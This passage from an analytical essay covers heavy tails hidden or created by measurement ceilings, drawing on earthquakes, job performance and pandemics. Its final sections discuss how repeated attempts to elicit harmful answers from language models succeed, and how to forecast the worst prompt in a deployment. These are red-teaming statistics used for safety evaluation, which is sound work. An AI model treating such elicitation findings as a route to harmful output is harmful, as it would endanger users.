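In *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system*, Ahmad and Dobson (2026) use this relation to track power failures. They analysed six years of records from a utility in the northeastern United States, with 558 events of at least ten line outages each. The largest event had 1,540. The average logarithm of event size, relative to 9.5 outages, was 0.769, so the tail index was its reciprocal, 1.3. They use 9.5 rather than 10 to correct for the fact that outages come in whole numbers. They take logarithms because the averages are then much more stable. Estimating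 their index with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 200 large events, or two years of data. Without logarithms, it would take about 1,090 events and nearly 12 years.

That stability makes the index useful, but it also makes differences in risk look small. The average logarithm was 0.972 for events caused mainly by trees and 0.399 for events from causes other than trees and weather, a factor of 2.4. When the fitted tails are converted back to outages, the one-in-100 event is about 830 outages for trees and 60 for the other causes, a factor of 14.

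In the 2020 book, Taleb shows the gap between the two scales by simulating a million growth rates from an exponential distribution. Their sample kurtosis was 9. After the rates were converted to sizes, it was about a million, close to the maximum for a sample that large, because a single draw dwarfed all the others. Taleb warns that small errors in the rate become explosive in the conversion. The capability scale of Ho and colleagues is logarithmic in the time horizon, so an error of 0.1 units changes the horizon by a factor of 1.4, and an error of 0.5 units by a factor of 6.3. A reader can recover the tail from such a scale by converting back and carrying the error through the conversion.

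### Noise at the ceiling

Converting back from a saturating score is much riskier. Solving the Hill curve for the exposure gives

X = K × (Y / (1 − Y))^(1/n)

which has no upper limit as Y approaches 1. Take K = 10, n = 2 and a system with a true score of 0.99, which corresponds to an exposure of 99.5. On 500 independent items, it gets five wrong on average. If it happens to get only one wrong, which has a probability of 3.3%, the formula gives an exposure of 223. If it gets none wrong, which has a probability of 0.7%, the formula gives infinity. Bad luck has a milder effect: ten wrong answers still imply an exposure of 70.

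If a thousand identical systems took this test, about 33 would appear to have more than twice their real exposure, and about seven would appear to have unlimited exposure. An analyst who treated the scores as exact would find a heavy tail in a population with no variation. The same asymmetry can inflate an estimated time horizon when a model fails only a few tasks.

The false tail has a predictable index. Let u be the measured distance from the ceiling, and suppose that errors spread it smoothly, so that its density at zero is some positive number g. Near the ceiling, X is close to K × u^(−1/n), and therefore

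P(estimated X > x) ≈ P(u < (K/x)^n) ≈ g × (K/x)^n

This is a power law with index n, whatever the true distribution of X. Newman describes the general mechanism, in which a negative power of a quantity with a smooth density at zero has a power-law tail. In a simulated magnet, the changes in magnetization were roughly normal, but dividing them by a magnetization that was sometimes near zero gave a power law. Newman measured a density exponent of 1.98, against a predicted 2. *A Heavy-Tailed Algebra for Probabilistic Programming* (2023) proves the case n = 1, a simple reciprocal. The reciprocal's density falls like x^(−2), so its tail index is 1 and its mean is infinite.

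With K = 10 and n = 2 as before, a true score of 0.995 corresponds to an exposure of 141. If every system has this true score, but grading errors spread the measured scores evenly between 0.99 and 1, then after inversion one system in 100 appears to have an exposure above 1,000, and one in 10,000 appears to be above 10,000. A log-log plot of these estimates would show a nearly straight line with a tail index of 2.

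A real power law with an index equal to n would produce the same plot, because it also gives the shortfall a flat density at zero. An estimated index close to the curve's n is therefore reason to suspect an artefact, but not proof of one. Noise can also make a genuine tail look too thin in the finite estimates. If the true α is below n, noise smooths the scores near the ceiling and raises the apparent index to n.

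Inverting the curve magnifies errors in the score, but variation in ability itself is less of a problem. Taleb's book states that the sum of a power-law variable and a thin-tailed one keeps the power law's index, so modest day-to-day variation in a system's real ability would leave the tail of ability unchanged.

Researchers handle perfect scores in several ways, but none recovers the missing exposure. *Rasch Analysis of the Mathematics Self Concept Questionnaire* (2018) removes people with perfect scores because its estimation formula would otherwise divide by zero. In a study of extremes, this discards the cases of most interest. Another approach treats a perfect score as if it included a fraction of a mistake. In the example with 500 items, half a mistake gives an exposure of 316 and a quarter of a mistake gives 447, and there is no basis in the data for choosing between them.

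A third approach adds prior assumptions about ability. Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, re-analysed LSAT answers on a scale where 100% means mastery of every task in the domain. Examinees with perfect scores received estimates of 67%, 75% or 100%, depending on the estimator.

More items do help if the true score is below the ceiling. On 5,000 items, a system with a true score of 0.99 has practically no chance of a perfect result, and the middle 95% of its estimates run from about 88 to 117. A system with a true score of 0.999999 would almost always get another perfect score on the same items.

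### The choice of unit

All of these calculations assume that the exposure has a natural unit, which is open to serious objection. Taleb's percentile-matching map turns a power law into an exact bell curve. It has no ceiling, preserves everyone's rank and loses no information, yet it removes the heavy tail completely. For a large exposure x, the new value grows only about as fast as √(2α ln x).

The map also works in reverse. We can relabel a height that is y standard deviations above the mean as (1 − Φ(y))^(−1/1.5), where Φ(y) is the share of people who are shorter. Someone three standard deviations above the mean then has a "height" of 82, and someone six standard deviations above has one of about a million. The relabelled heights follow a power law with an index of 1.5, although people's actual heights haven't changed.

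The new scale is silly for human height because centimetres are already available and useful. Ability has no such default scale. Choi points out that any strictly increasing transformation of an ability scale fits the answers equally well if the item parameters change to match, so the origin and unit have to come from outside the data. *A new degree of freedom for opinion dynamics models* (2020) similarly observes that if S is a valid scale for ordering opinions, so are S² and e^S. When only the order is fixed, the heaviness of the tail depends on which scale is chosen. Choi's family of models includes one in which ability runs from 0 to 1 and another in which it has no upper limit, and Choi treats the choice between them as theoretical, not empirical.

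This affects conclusions about AI. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, notes that the index of Ho and colleagues supports only relative comparisons between models. One of the audit's findings replicated on Chatbot Arena ratings, which are based on people's preferences between pairs of answers, but not on an index by the firm Artificial Analysis.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025), a paper on wellbeing surveys, recommends that analysts routinely report whether a result holds under monotonic transformations of the scale. Rankings and percentiles pass this check, but no tail index can, because a suitable transformation can give the index any value.

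The usual reply is that some units matter for reasons unrelated to statistics. Deaths, dollars and attempts at an attack can all be added up, so their totals and averages have a clear meaning. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) accepts that the choice of variable can generate a power law, but argues that in many cases this choice is the most natural one and not an artefact. The reply works for harm, because a heavy tail in deaths is a fact about how many people die, and putting deaths on a logarithmic scale doesn't change how many die.

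For capability, hours of human time are the best candidate, but they are only partly suitable. Nguyen and Fithian find that human time predicts the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI well overall, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where the relationship is flat. Hours also have a plain meaning to an employer. But METR could not obtain valid human timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead, so part of the scale rests on judgement. Time horizons also cannot be added together as deaths can. A system might finish ten ten-hour tasks in a row and still fail a single 100-hour task.

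The gap between hours and harm is larger. Suppose that time horizons across systems follow a power law with an index of 1.5. If the damage a system can do grows with the square root of its horizon, damage has an index of 3 and a finite variance. If damage grows with the square of the horizon, it has an index of 0.75 and an infinite mean. Both assumptions fit the same horizons and test results. A heavy tail in hours is therefore evidence about the length of work AI systems can take on, but it is little evidence about harm until someone has measured how harm grows with that length.

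The conditions in the table below are for an exposure measured in a unit that matters for the question, except in the last row. "Too low" means the measure makes extreme values look rarer or smaller than they are.

| Exposure | Curve or scale | Noise in the score | Aggregation | Measured tail risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, nearly all below K | Hill with n above 1, score read as exposure | Small | None | Too high |
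| Power law, reaching far above K | Hill, logistic or cap, score read as exposure | Small | None | Too low |
| Power-law number of people, capped harm to each | Harm per person | Any | Ignored | Too low |
| Power-law number of people, capped harm to each | Total harm, no ceiling | Small | Sum over everyone harmed | Right |
| Power law | Logarithm, read as if linear | Small | None | Too low |
| Power law | Logarithm, converted back | Small | None | Right |
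| Thin tail, or power law with α above n | Hill, inverted | Reaches the ceiling | None | Too high |
| Power law with α below n | Hill, inverted, perfect scores removed | Reaches the ceiling | None | Too low |
| Known only in order | Any | Any | None | Undefined |

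## Evidence from earthquakes, job performance and pandemics

Researchers studying earthquakes, job performance and pandemics have all had to work out whether a measure was hiding a heavy tail or producing one. This was easiest for seismologists, because they could also measure the same earthquakes on a scale with no upper limit.

### Earthquakes above magnitude 8

An earthquake's magnitude is a logarithm, originally of how far a seismograph's needle swung. Each of the older scales measures ground motion at one period, the time between wave crests. Richter's local magnitude and the later body-wave magnitude use waves with a period of about one second, and surface-wave magnitude uses waves of about 20 seconds. Hanks and Kanamori (1979) point out in *A Moment Magnitude Scale* that these scales have an upper limit in practice, though not in principle. The highest reported values were about 7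 for body waves and 8.3 for surface waves. In more than 40 years of southern California measurements, the highest reported local magnitude was 6.8.

The limit is instrument saturation. Earthquakes keep getting larger, but the instruments pick up only a certain range of waves, and larger earthquakes put more of their energy into slow waves. Main (1985), in *Seismotectonics and Seismic Hazard in Areas of Differing Crustal Deformation Rates*, explains that one earthquake can release twice the energy of another without a higher measured magnitude. According to Hanks and Kanamori, the fast waves from a very large earthquake reflect how rock fails at single places along the fault, and no longer the size of the whole break.

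Moment magnitude avoids the problem by starting from a physical quantity, the seismic moment. The moment is the stiffness of the rock, multiplied by the area of the fault that broke and by the average distance it slipped. Seismologists can estimate it from very slow waves, from the area over which aftershocks occur, or from measurements of the fault in the field. With the moment M₀ in dyne-centimetres, Hanks and Kanamori define

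M = (2/3) × log₁₀ M₀ − 10.7

This formula agrees with local magnitudes from 3 to 7 and with surface-wave magnitudes from 5 to 7.5, so seismologists could check the new scale against the old ones before using it for larger earthquakes. The scales disagree on the 1952 Kern County earthquake in California, which had a local magnitude of 7.2, a moment magnitude of 7.5 and a surface-wave magnitude of 7.7. Hanks and Kanamori attribute the low local magnitude to saturation. A formula alone could not correct the old readings: Geller and Kanamori (1977), in *Magnitudes of great shallow earthquakes from 1904 to 1952*, warn of large errors when researchers infer moments from surface-wave magnitudes, because that scale saturates at about 8.0.

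Much of the tail lies above that level. Small and medium earthquakes follow the Gutenberg-Richter law, which gives the number N of earthquakes of at least magnitude m as

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

The b-value in the Gutenberg-Richter law is between 0.5 and 1.5 in most regions (Main). Each unit of magnitude multiplies the seismic moment by 10^1.5, or about 32, so the law is a power law in the moment, with a tail index of b/1.5. At b = 1 the index is 0.67, and the mean moment would be infinite if nothing limited the size of an earthquake. If the law held with b = 1 up to magnitude 9.1 and no earthquake were larger, earthquakes above 8.3 would account for about 60% of all the moment released. Surface-wave magnitude can't be used to distinguish the sizes of these earthquakes.

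A saturated scale can also make the tail look thin. Main reproduces a plot of the world's earthquake belts in which the counts fall below the straight line above magnitude 8, and suggests that the instruments could be the cause. Main reports that Chinnery and North corrected the global figures for saturation in 1975 and found that the line continued up to the largest events. Extending the line a little further implied an earthquake of about magnitude 9.9 about every 50 years. Saturation can't explain why some regional plots, such as New Zealand's, bend below magnitude 8, because the surface-wave scale still works at those magnitudes. A shortage of very large earthquakes in the record may therefore come from the instrument in one data set and from the rock in another.

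### The first estimate for Tohoku

The earthquake off the Tohoku coast of Japan at 14:46 on 11 March 2011 was the largest in the country's instrumental record. The Japan Meteorological Agency aims to issue a first tsunami warning within about three minutes of an earthquake, because tsunami waves can reach the coast soon after that. *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013), the agency's report, explains that it estimated the earthquake's size quickly by using its own magnitude scale, which is based on seismic waves with periods of up to about five seconds. At those periods, an earthquake well above magnitude 8 looks much like a smaller one.

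The scale gave a magnitude of 7.9. The agency considered this figure sound because research had led it to expect an earthquake of magnitude 7 to 8 in that area. The final moment magnitude was 9.0, so the earthquake's seismic moment was about 45 times that of an earthquake with a moment magnitude of 7.9.

The agency looked up the estimated magnitude and location in a database of simulated tsunamis. At 14:50 it forecast waves of 6 metres for Miyagi prefecture and 3 metres for Iwate and Fukushima. It then tried to calculate a moment magnitude, which normally takes about 15 minutes, but the shaking had exceeded the range of most of Japan's broadband seismometers.

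A GPS buoy about 10 kilometres offshore recorded a steep rise in sea level at about 15:10. Four minutes later the agency raised its forecast to more than 10 metres for Miyagi and 6 metres for the other two prefectures. At 15:30 it extended the forecast of more than 10 metres along the coast from Iwate southwards. By then the first large waves were arriving (Ozaki, 2011, *Outline of the 2011 off the Pacific coast of Tohoku Earthquake*). The agency obtained a moment magnitude of 8.8 from overseas stations only after these upgrades.

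A more accurate magnitude may have been available sooner. Segawa reported in the newspaper Asahi Shimbun (*Correct magnitude of March 11 quake not used in tsunami warnings*) that one of the agency's observatories had calculated the magnitude accurately within ten minutes, but that the agency did not use it to revise the early warnings. The agency acknowledges that it also had no procedure yet for updating warnings with data from sea-floor pressure gauges, which lay farther out than the buoys. A second measure is of little use in an emergency unless someone has decided beforehand when it should override the first.

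About 20,000 people died or went missing. The Japan Meteorological Agency thinks the low forecasts may have led some people to expect the seawalls to hold, and possibly delayed evacuation. It also criticises its own early reports of small first waves, such as one of 0.2 metres, which may have led people to think the danger was minor.

The tide gauges had ceilings too. At Ofunato, the gauge gave a height of "8.0 meters or higher" because its data stopped before the sea reached its peak. The agency later found traces of the tsunami up to 16 metres high around the station.

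Since March 2013 the agency has checked for underestimates, for example by measuring slower waves and mapping the area of strong shaking. If a check raises doubts, the agency bases its first warning on the largest earthquake considered possible in the area and uses the word "Huge" instead of a height. It has also installed 80 seismometers that can record a huge earthquake without saturating. Its forecasts still have a top class, "over 10 m", but this limit does less harm than the old one because a forecast in the top class already calls for the strongest response.

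Moment magnitude settled whether the older scales saturate, but the shape of the tail remains unsettled. In *Convergence of the frequency-size distribution of global earthquakes*, Bell, Naylor and Main (2013) used a worldwide catalogue of moments from 1977 to July 2012 to compare the unbounded Gutenberg-Richter law with a version that follows it up to a "corner" and then falls off exponentially. They scored each law on its fit, with a penalty for the second law's extra parameter.

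By late 2004 the data clearly favoured the law with a corner, estimated at magnitude 8.0. After the Sumatra earthquake that December, the data favoured the unbounded law instead, and the Tohoku earthquake strengthened the case for it. The best estimate of the corner rose to 8.6 after Sumatra and to 9.0 after Tohoku, but the slope of the line for smaller earthquakes had been stable since 1990.

Bell and colleagues still doubt that the tail is unbounded. Of 10,000 catalogues they simulated from the unbounded law, only one favoured the corner as strongly as the real data had before Sumatra. They propose that each region has its own upper limit, and that the catalogue does not yet include the largest earthquake many regions can produce. The catalogue also understates the size of the Sumatra earthquake, because its standard method treats the source as a single point, which is a poor approximation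 for such a long rupture.

### Star performers and rating scales

Personnel psychology had the opposite problem, a measure that could produce a bell curve from almost any group of workers. *The Best and the Rest* (O'Boyle and Aguinis, 2012) traces such measures back more than half a century. In 1961, for instance, Schultz and Siegel made raters use a seven-point scale and spread their answers in roughly a bell curve. When supervisors put most of their staff in one category and a few at the top, researchers treated this as a bias to correct. Analysts were also advised to drop an employee with exceptionally high sales from the data, or to lower the figure to a more "reasonable" one.

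On a seven-point scale, someone who sells fifty times the average gets at most a seven. A bell curve of ratings is therefore no evidence that sales follow a bell curve, even when answers aren't forced.

O'Boyle and Aguinis excluded samples that relied only on supervisors' ratings and looked for measures with higher ceilings. Their five studies cover 198 samples with a total of 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. The measures include publications, award nominations, votes and home runs. For each sample, they fitted a bell curve and a Pareto distribution, which is a power law, and used a chi-square statistic to compare the errors. They concluded that individual performance follows a power law.

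The largest study counted articles by 490,185 researchers in the top five journals of 54 fields between January 2000 and June 2009. The Pareto distribution fitted better than the bell curve in every field. Its average misfit was 23,888, compared with over 44 trillion for the bell curve.

The second number is less informative than it looks. A chi-square statistic divides each squared error by the count that the curve predicts, and a bell curve predicts almost nobody far above the mean. In a field of 9,000 people, it predicts about 6 × 10^−12 people more than eight standard deviations above the mean. If that range forms one cell of the comparison, a single person in it adds about 180 billion to the misfit. A misfit of trillions rules out the bell curve, but it doesn't show that a power law is correct. With a misfit of 23,888, the power law doesn't fit closely either.

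Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the choice of measures may have caused the extreme skew. They set out seven criteria that data must meet before anyone can infer from them how job performance is distributed. For example, the data should reflect what workers do, combine many behaviours and include the full range of performers. When they measured behaviour instead of output, they found distributions closer to normal, though they did not deny that departures from normality occur.

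Marritt's newsletter article on the dispute, *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, calls the point about the full range their key demonstration. It is easy to check with an example. Suppose that ability in a population follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and that a profession admits only people above 130. Within the profession, scores just above 130 are the most common, and higher scores become steadily rarer. About one member in 700 scores above 160. A bell curve fitted to the members alone predicts fewer than one in a million, while a fitted Pareto distribution predicts one in 150. Comparing the two fits would favour the Pareto, although the population contains no power law.

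Many of O'Boyle and Aguinis's samples are open to this objection. Their sample of researchers includes only people who had already published in a leading journal, and professional athletes have passed several rounds of selection. But selection alone can't create a heavy tail. The Pareto fitted in the example has a tail index of about 24, so even its one-in-a-million member would score only about 230. If the best performers in a field produce dozens of times as much as a typical member, something besides selection must explain the gap.

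A distribution with a heavier tail than a bell curve need not be a power law. When many independent factors multiply each other, such as skill, working hours and the quality of colleagues, the result tends towards a log-normal distribution. Studies that compare only a bell curve with a Pareto distribution, which is a power law, omit this alternative. It is a serious one, since nearly all of the 2007 tests of supposed power laws also failed to rule out the log-normal. Distinguishing a log-normal from a power law requires directly comparing their fits among the very top performers, and even a large sample has few of them.

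The two sides also measured different things, behaviour and results. Small differences in behaviour can lead to large differences in results, and two salespeople with equally good pitches can sell very different amounts if one has a far larger market. Behaviour could therefore follow a bell curve while sales had a heavy tail, and both sides would be right about their own data. O'Boyle and Aguinis's evidence shows that ratings are a poor guide to extremes of output, and they make a strong case that forced ratings hide the underlying distribution. But they left out samples that had only supervisors' ratings, so their data can't show how much of the tail a rating scale removes. Measures of behaviour can't show this either, because a normal distribution of behaviour is compatible with almost any distribution of results.

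The award nominations in O'Boyle and Aguinis's data are the closest to a middle case. They also depend on raters' judgement, but they have no fixed maximum, so one person can collect any number of them. However, they may reflect fame as much as performance, and average performers don't receive them.

### Pandemic deaths and the size of the world

Unlike a capped benchmark score, a pandemic's death toll is limited only by the number of people alive. Cirillo and Taleb (2020) tried to estimate a heavy tail within that limit in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*. They collected data on 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The largest, the Black Death, killed an estimated 137.5 million.

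In this record the biggest event dominates the total so strongly that the mean never settles down, which is a sign that it might be infinite. Because the limited population rules that out, Cirillo and Taleb convert the number of deaths Y into a "dual" variable Z that has no upper limit:

Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

L is the smallest number of deaths that counts, and H is the world's population, which the researchers set at 7.7 billion. The conversion barely changes the death toll of any event on record. The Black Death's toll becomes 138.7 million. Near H, the conversion stretches the scale, so 7 billion deaths would become 18.5 billion, and Y equal to H would become infinite. The researchers fit a tail to Z using methods for unbounded quantities, then convert the result back into deaths.

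They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 25 of the 72 events that killed more than about 200,000 people. Its shape parameter, the extreme value index, was 1.62, so α is about 0.62. After conversion, the mean for events above the threshold was 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded mean of 13.9 million. They call the higher figure the shadow mean, because the data do not show it directly. With the smaller epidemics included, the conversion raised the mean from 4.9 million to 7 million.

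The shape parameter has a standard error of 0.52, so a range of two standard errors either way puts the tail index between 0.38 and 1.7. The mean of Z is finite in the upper part of that range. Cirillo and Taleb concede that the estimated mean could become finite with more data, but add that the variance would still be infinite and the sample mean unreliable.

The paper's table also shows how a record can understate the size of an event that is still under way. It lists Covid-19 with 133,500 deaths, the count in April 2020. That was below the threshold, so the tail was fitted without the pandemic that prompted the paper. The death toll later rose far above the threshold.

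Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, objects that the conversion has no physical basis. It maps the largest values of Z to death tolls just below the world's population, where the probability density rises without limit. Scores concentrate near their upper limit in the same way when a logistic curve converts a power-law exposure into a score. Corral sees no reason to give so much weight to epidemics that kill nearly everyone.

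Although the weight is a small probability, it accounts for much of the mean. With Corral's figures, a population of 8 billion and a simple power law above 200,000 deaths, about one large epidemic in 700 would kill more than 63% of humanity. In a simplified version of the conversion, Corral counts each of these epidemics as exactly 8 billion deaths, and together they contribute more than 11 million to a mean of 29.9 million.

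Corral also calculated the mean under other assumptions about the far tail, keeping the index at 0.62 throughout:

| Assumption about the far tail | Mean deaths in epidemics above 200,000 |
|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb's conversion | 26.5 million |
| A variant of the conversion, equally arbitrary | 3.9 million |
| Power law that stops at the world's population | 18.3 million |
| Power law with an exponential decline on the scale of the whole population | 16.3 million |
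| Power law with an exponential decline on the scale of 1% of the population | 2.7 million |
| No assumption, average of the record | 14.0 million |

The first figure is higher than the published 20.1 million because Corral started from a simple power law rather than the fitted generalized Pareto. Even the sharp cut-off gives a lower mean than the conversion, although Cirillo and Taleb meant their limit to be the gentler one.

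The recorded epidemics are not enough to distinguish between most of these rows. Corral shows that the conversion and the sharp cut-off give nearly the same probabilities up to about a billion deaths, and that a sample of 72 epidemics has only about a 1% chance of including one that large. A 50% chance would require roughly 3,500 epidemics, which would take about 118,000 years at the rate in Cirillo and Taleb's table. Corral concludes that calculating the mean is pointless because the result depends on the chosen model, and recommends other measures of risk. As with a capped benchmark, data on the extremes are missing, but here the reason is that no recorded epidemic has killed a billion people, rather than that such a toll couldn't be recorded.

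Corral's objection undermines the figure of 20.1 million more than the warning behind it. Neither side trusts the recorded average, and Cirillo and Taleb's argument against treating pandemics like car accidents does not depend on the exact mean. But the power law they fitted is less secure than they suggest. Corral cites earlier work on data from their field in which other distributions, including a truncated log-normal with finite moments, fitted the epidemics better.

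### What a second measure could settle

Seismologists could settle their dispute because seismic moment and the older magnitude scales measure the same earthquakes and agree over a wide range. Agreement at magnitude 6 gave them reason to trust moment at magnitude 9, where the two diverge. A few large earthquakes were enough to show that the older scales had a ceiling, but the shape of the tail was still uncertain after 35 years of moment data. Similarly, a few results from longer AI tests can show that older scores have a ceiling, but they can't settle the shape of the tail.

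There are many measures of job performance besides ratings, but most of them measure something different from what ratings do. Sales figures can test a rating scale only if both cover the same workers, including ordinary and poor performers, over the same period. Researchers also have to decide whether the scale is meant to measure effort, skill or money earned. If it is meant to measure behaviour, a heavy tail in sales does not prove that the scale saturates.

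More accurate death counts would barely improve estimates of the tail for pandemics. Cirillo and Taleb altered every count at random by up to 20%, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that the shape parameter varied with a standard deviation of only 0.10. That is much smaller than its standard error of 0.52, which comes mainly from having so few large events. Corral suggests using the location of each death to measure how the largest outbreaks grow with the size of the region. Epidemics need not spread through a whole population, so the effective limit on deaths may be far below 8 billion. Historical records rarely include where each victim died. Corral proposes computer simulations as an alternative, but the simulated epidemics would have to spread in the same way as real ones, and nobody yet knows which models meet that requirement.

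## Experiments on how success and failure vary from prompt to prompt

Researchers can send the same prompt to a language model 10,000 times and count how often the answer is correct or harmful. This gives a rate for each prompt. A benchmark usually reports only the average of these rates, and very different sets of rates can have the same average.

Suppose two models each answer 1,000 prompts once in a safety test. Model A has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer to each prompt. Model B always gives a harmful answer to ten of the prompts and never to the other 990. Both should give harmful answers to about 1% of the prompts. If users then send each prompt 100 times, model A will give at least one harmful answer to about 634 of the prompts, while model B will still do so for only ten. But anyone who finds one of those ten can get a harmful answer from model B every time they send it.

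The number of attempts needed for a first success can have a heavy tail, even though the success rate cannot because it is bounded. The average number of attempts for a given prompt is one divided by its success rate, so it grows without limit as the rate approaches zero.

### Why average failure falls so slowly

If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then the probability that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. At p = 0.01, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

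With repeated attempts, the average failure rate over a whole benchmark falls far more slowly than the failure rate on a single problem. In 2024, Brown and colleagues gave models many attempts at mathematics problems and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The negative logarithm of the average success rate was close to a × k^(−b), a power law in the number of attempts k. Hughes and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeatedly tried to make models give harmful answers. When the success rate is near 1, its negative logarithm almost equals the failure rate, so the average failure rate follows nearly the same power law.

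Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained how exponential decline on every problem can produce a power law in the average. Let f(p) be the density of success probabilities across problems. The average failure rate after k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k × f(p). For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is tiny unless p is around 1/k or smaller. Only the hardest problems still matter, so the result depends on the shape of f near zero. If f(p) is close to C × p^(b−1) there, substituting z = kp gives

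average failure ≈ C × k^(−b) × ∫ z^(b−1) e^(−z) dz = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

The gamma function Γ(b) is constant for any given b. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions: if the average follows k^(−b), then the density near zero behaves like p^(b−1). Averages therefore contain information about the hardest problems if k is large enough.

Two later papers derive the same law. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives it for any difficulty distribution that follows a power law at small p. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) also covers the opposite case, in which the density vanishes very rapidly near p = 0 and average failure falls faster than any power of k.

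Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on Brown's data for 128 mathematics problems, with 10,000 attempts at each. The models were from the Pythia family and had 70 million to 12 billion parameters. On each problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The exponents fitted to the averages ranged from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest.

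They found similar exponents, from 0.26 to 0.49, in Hughes's data on 159 harmful requests to commercial models. The exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose average success rate rose faster than any power law allows. Every request had drawn a harmful answer from this model within the permitted number of attempts, so no request had a success rate near zero that would slow the rise in the average. This supports the explanation, because the power law disappeared where its supposed cause was missing. The evidence is a little less clean than for mathematics, since Hughes and colleagues stopped trying a request once it had succeeded and made their attempts in batches of 60.

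With an exponent of 0.3, halving the remaining failures takes about ten times as many attempts (2^(1/0.3)), and reducing them to a tenth takes about 2,150 times as many. But on a single problem with p = 0.01, another 69 attempts halve the chance of failure, no matter how many came before.

The theorem applies only when k is large, and the smaller Pythia models had not reached that range. The fitted curve for the smallest model gives an average success rate of 26% after 10,000 attempts, compared with 87% for the largest. At 26%, the negative logarithm of the success rate is 1.34 and the failure rate is 0.74, which are too far apart for one to approximate the other. The exponents for the weaker models describe the data usefully but are poor evidence about the density at zero.

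### A heavy tail in the number of attempts

The same result can be restated in attempts. A problem with success probability p takes T = 1/p attempts on average, so T is above t exactly when p is below 1/t. Adding up the density from zero to 1/t gives

P(T > t) ≈ (C / b) × t^(−b)

This is a power law with tail index b. *DecompRL* (2026) derives the same tail from the fitted formula, under which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/b. The Gumbel is one of the three standard forms in extreme value theory. At b = 0.3, half of the problems that take more than t attempts also take more than 10t, and the mean number of attempts across problems is infinite. This tail is much heavier than the one Cirillo and Taleb fitted to epidemics, which has a tail index of 0.62.

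Success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 would already give the number of attempts a tail index of 1, so the infinite mean alone is not surprising. An index of 0.3 requires a density that rises steeply as the success probability approaches zero, because the benchmark contains a surplus of problems the model almost never solves. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest two reasons for this surplus. Benchmark designers deliberately include a spread of difficulty, and researchers pay more attention to data that show a striking pattern such as a power law. If they are right, the index depends partly on how people choose problems, and a random sample of real work could have a different one.

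The measurement also stops at 10,000 attempts per problem, so if a model fails every time, p might be 10^(−5), 10^(−9) or exactly zero. If a simple power law with b = 0.3 held for all 128 problems, the hardest would typically need about ten million times as many attempts as the easiest. To estimate the exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues counted the problems whose p was too small to measure and fitted a curve that put the same share of its probability below that limit. They still had to assume the curve's shape below the limit, as does anyone who extends a tail past a hard cap. If some problems are impossible for a model, the average failure rate levels off above zero and the power law ends, possibly far beyond the 10,000th attempt.

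Some of the same researchers later found a flaw in this method. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, simulated 10,000 problems with success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and made 100 attempts at each. The earlier method put too much weight near zero, which makes the tail in attempts look heavier than it is. On real data, the method consistently underestimated success at large numbers of attempts. A straight line fitted to the averages on logarithmic axes was worse and often predicted success rates above 100%.

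Their replacement method models the number of successes on each problem directly and makes more attempts at the hardest problems. The researchers compared methods on coding problems, mathematics problems and harmful requests. They gave each method 10,000 attempts in total and checked its predictions against the results of 10,000 attempts per problem. The new method's predictions were the closest. Kazdan and colleagues warn that some data sets may not follow a power law. They also could not measure success rates below one in 10,000.

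They also show how a fit to few attempts can miss the true tail. Suppose the average failure rate after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.01/k^0.3. The first term is much larger at first, but the second falls more slowly and overtakes it after about 620 attempts. On logarithmic axes, a straight line through the values at one and ten attempts predicts a failure rate of 0.011% after 10,000 attempts. The true rate is 0.072%, nearly seven times as high.

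All these calculations assume that attempts are independent. Kazdan and colleagues exclude methods that learn from earlier failures, such as correcting a program after seeing its error message. A person or AI agent who learns this way might need only ten attempts to solve a problem that would take thousands of independent ones, so a heavy tail in independent attempts need not mean a heavy tail in the time real work takes.

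### Forecasting the worst prompt

Mathematics problems that a model almost never solves are at the low end of the range of probabilities. The high end matters more for the safety of a deployed model, because it contains the prompts most likely to draw a harmful answer. A developer may test thousands of prompts before release, while users may send billions afterward.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict the worst of many prompts from a small sample. They started with each prompt's elicitation probability p, which is informative even if no sampled answer is harmful: a prompt with p = 0.001 is closer to causing trouble than one with p = 10^(−9), although a single answer to either will almost certainly be harmless. They then converted p to a score,

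ψ = −log(−log p)

The score has no upper or lower limit. It is −2.6 at p = 10^(−6), −1.5 at 0.01, 0.37 at 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.99. Jones and colleagues assumed that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ falls linearly as ψ rises. Many distributions have such a tail, including any whose maxima follow a Gumbel distribution with a fixed scale. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extended it to rarer prompts.

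A straight line with slope −s means that −log p for the worst of n prompts is proportional to n^(−1/s). For example, if the line puts the worst of 100 prompts at p = 10^(−6) and the worst of 1,000 at 10^(−5), −log p falls from 13.8 to 11.5, a ratio of 0.83. Each further tenfold increase in prompts multiplies −log p by the same ratio, so p is about 0.00007 for the worst of 10,000 and 0.0003 for the worst of 100,000. The most dangerous prompt in a large deployment could therefore be hundreds of times more likely to cause harm than the most dangerous one in a small test.

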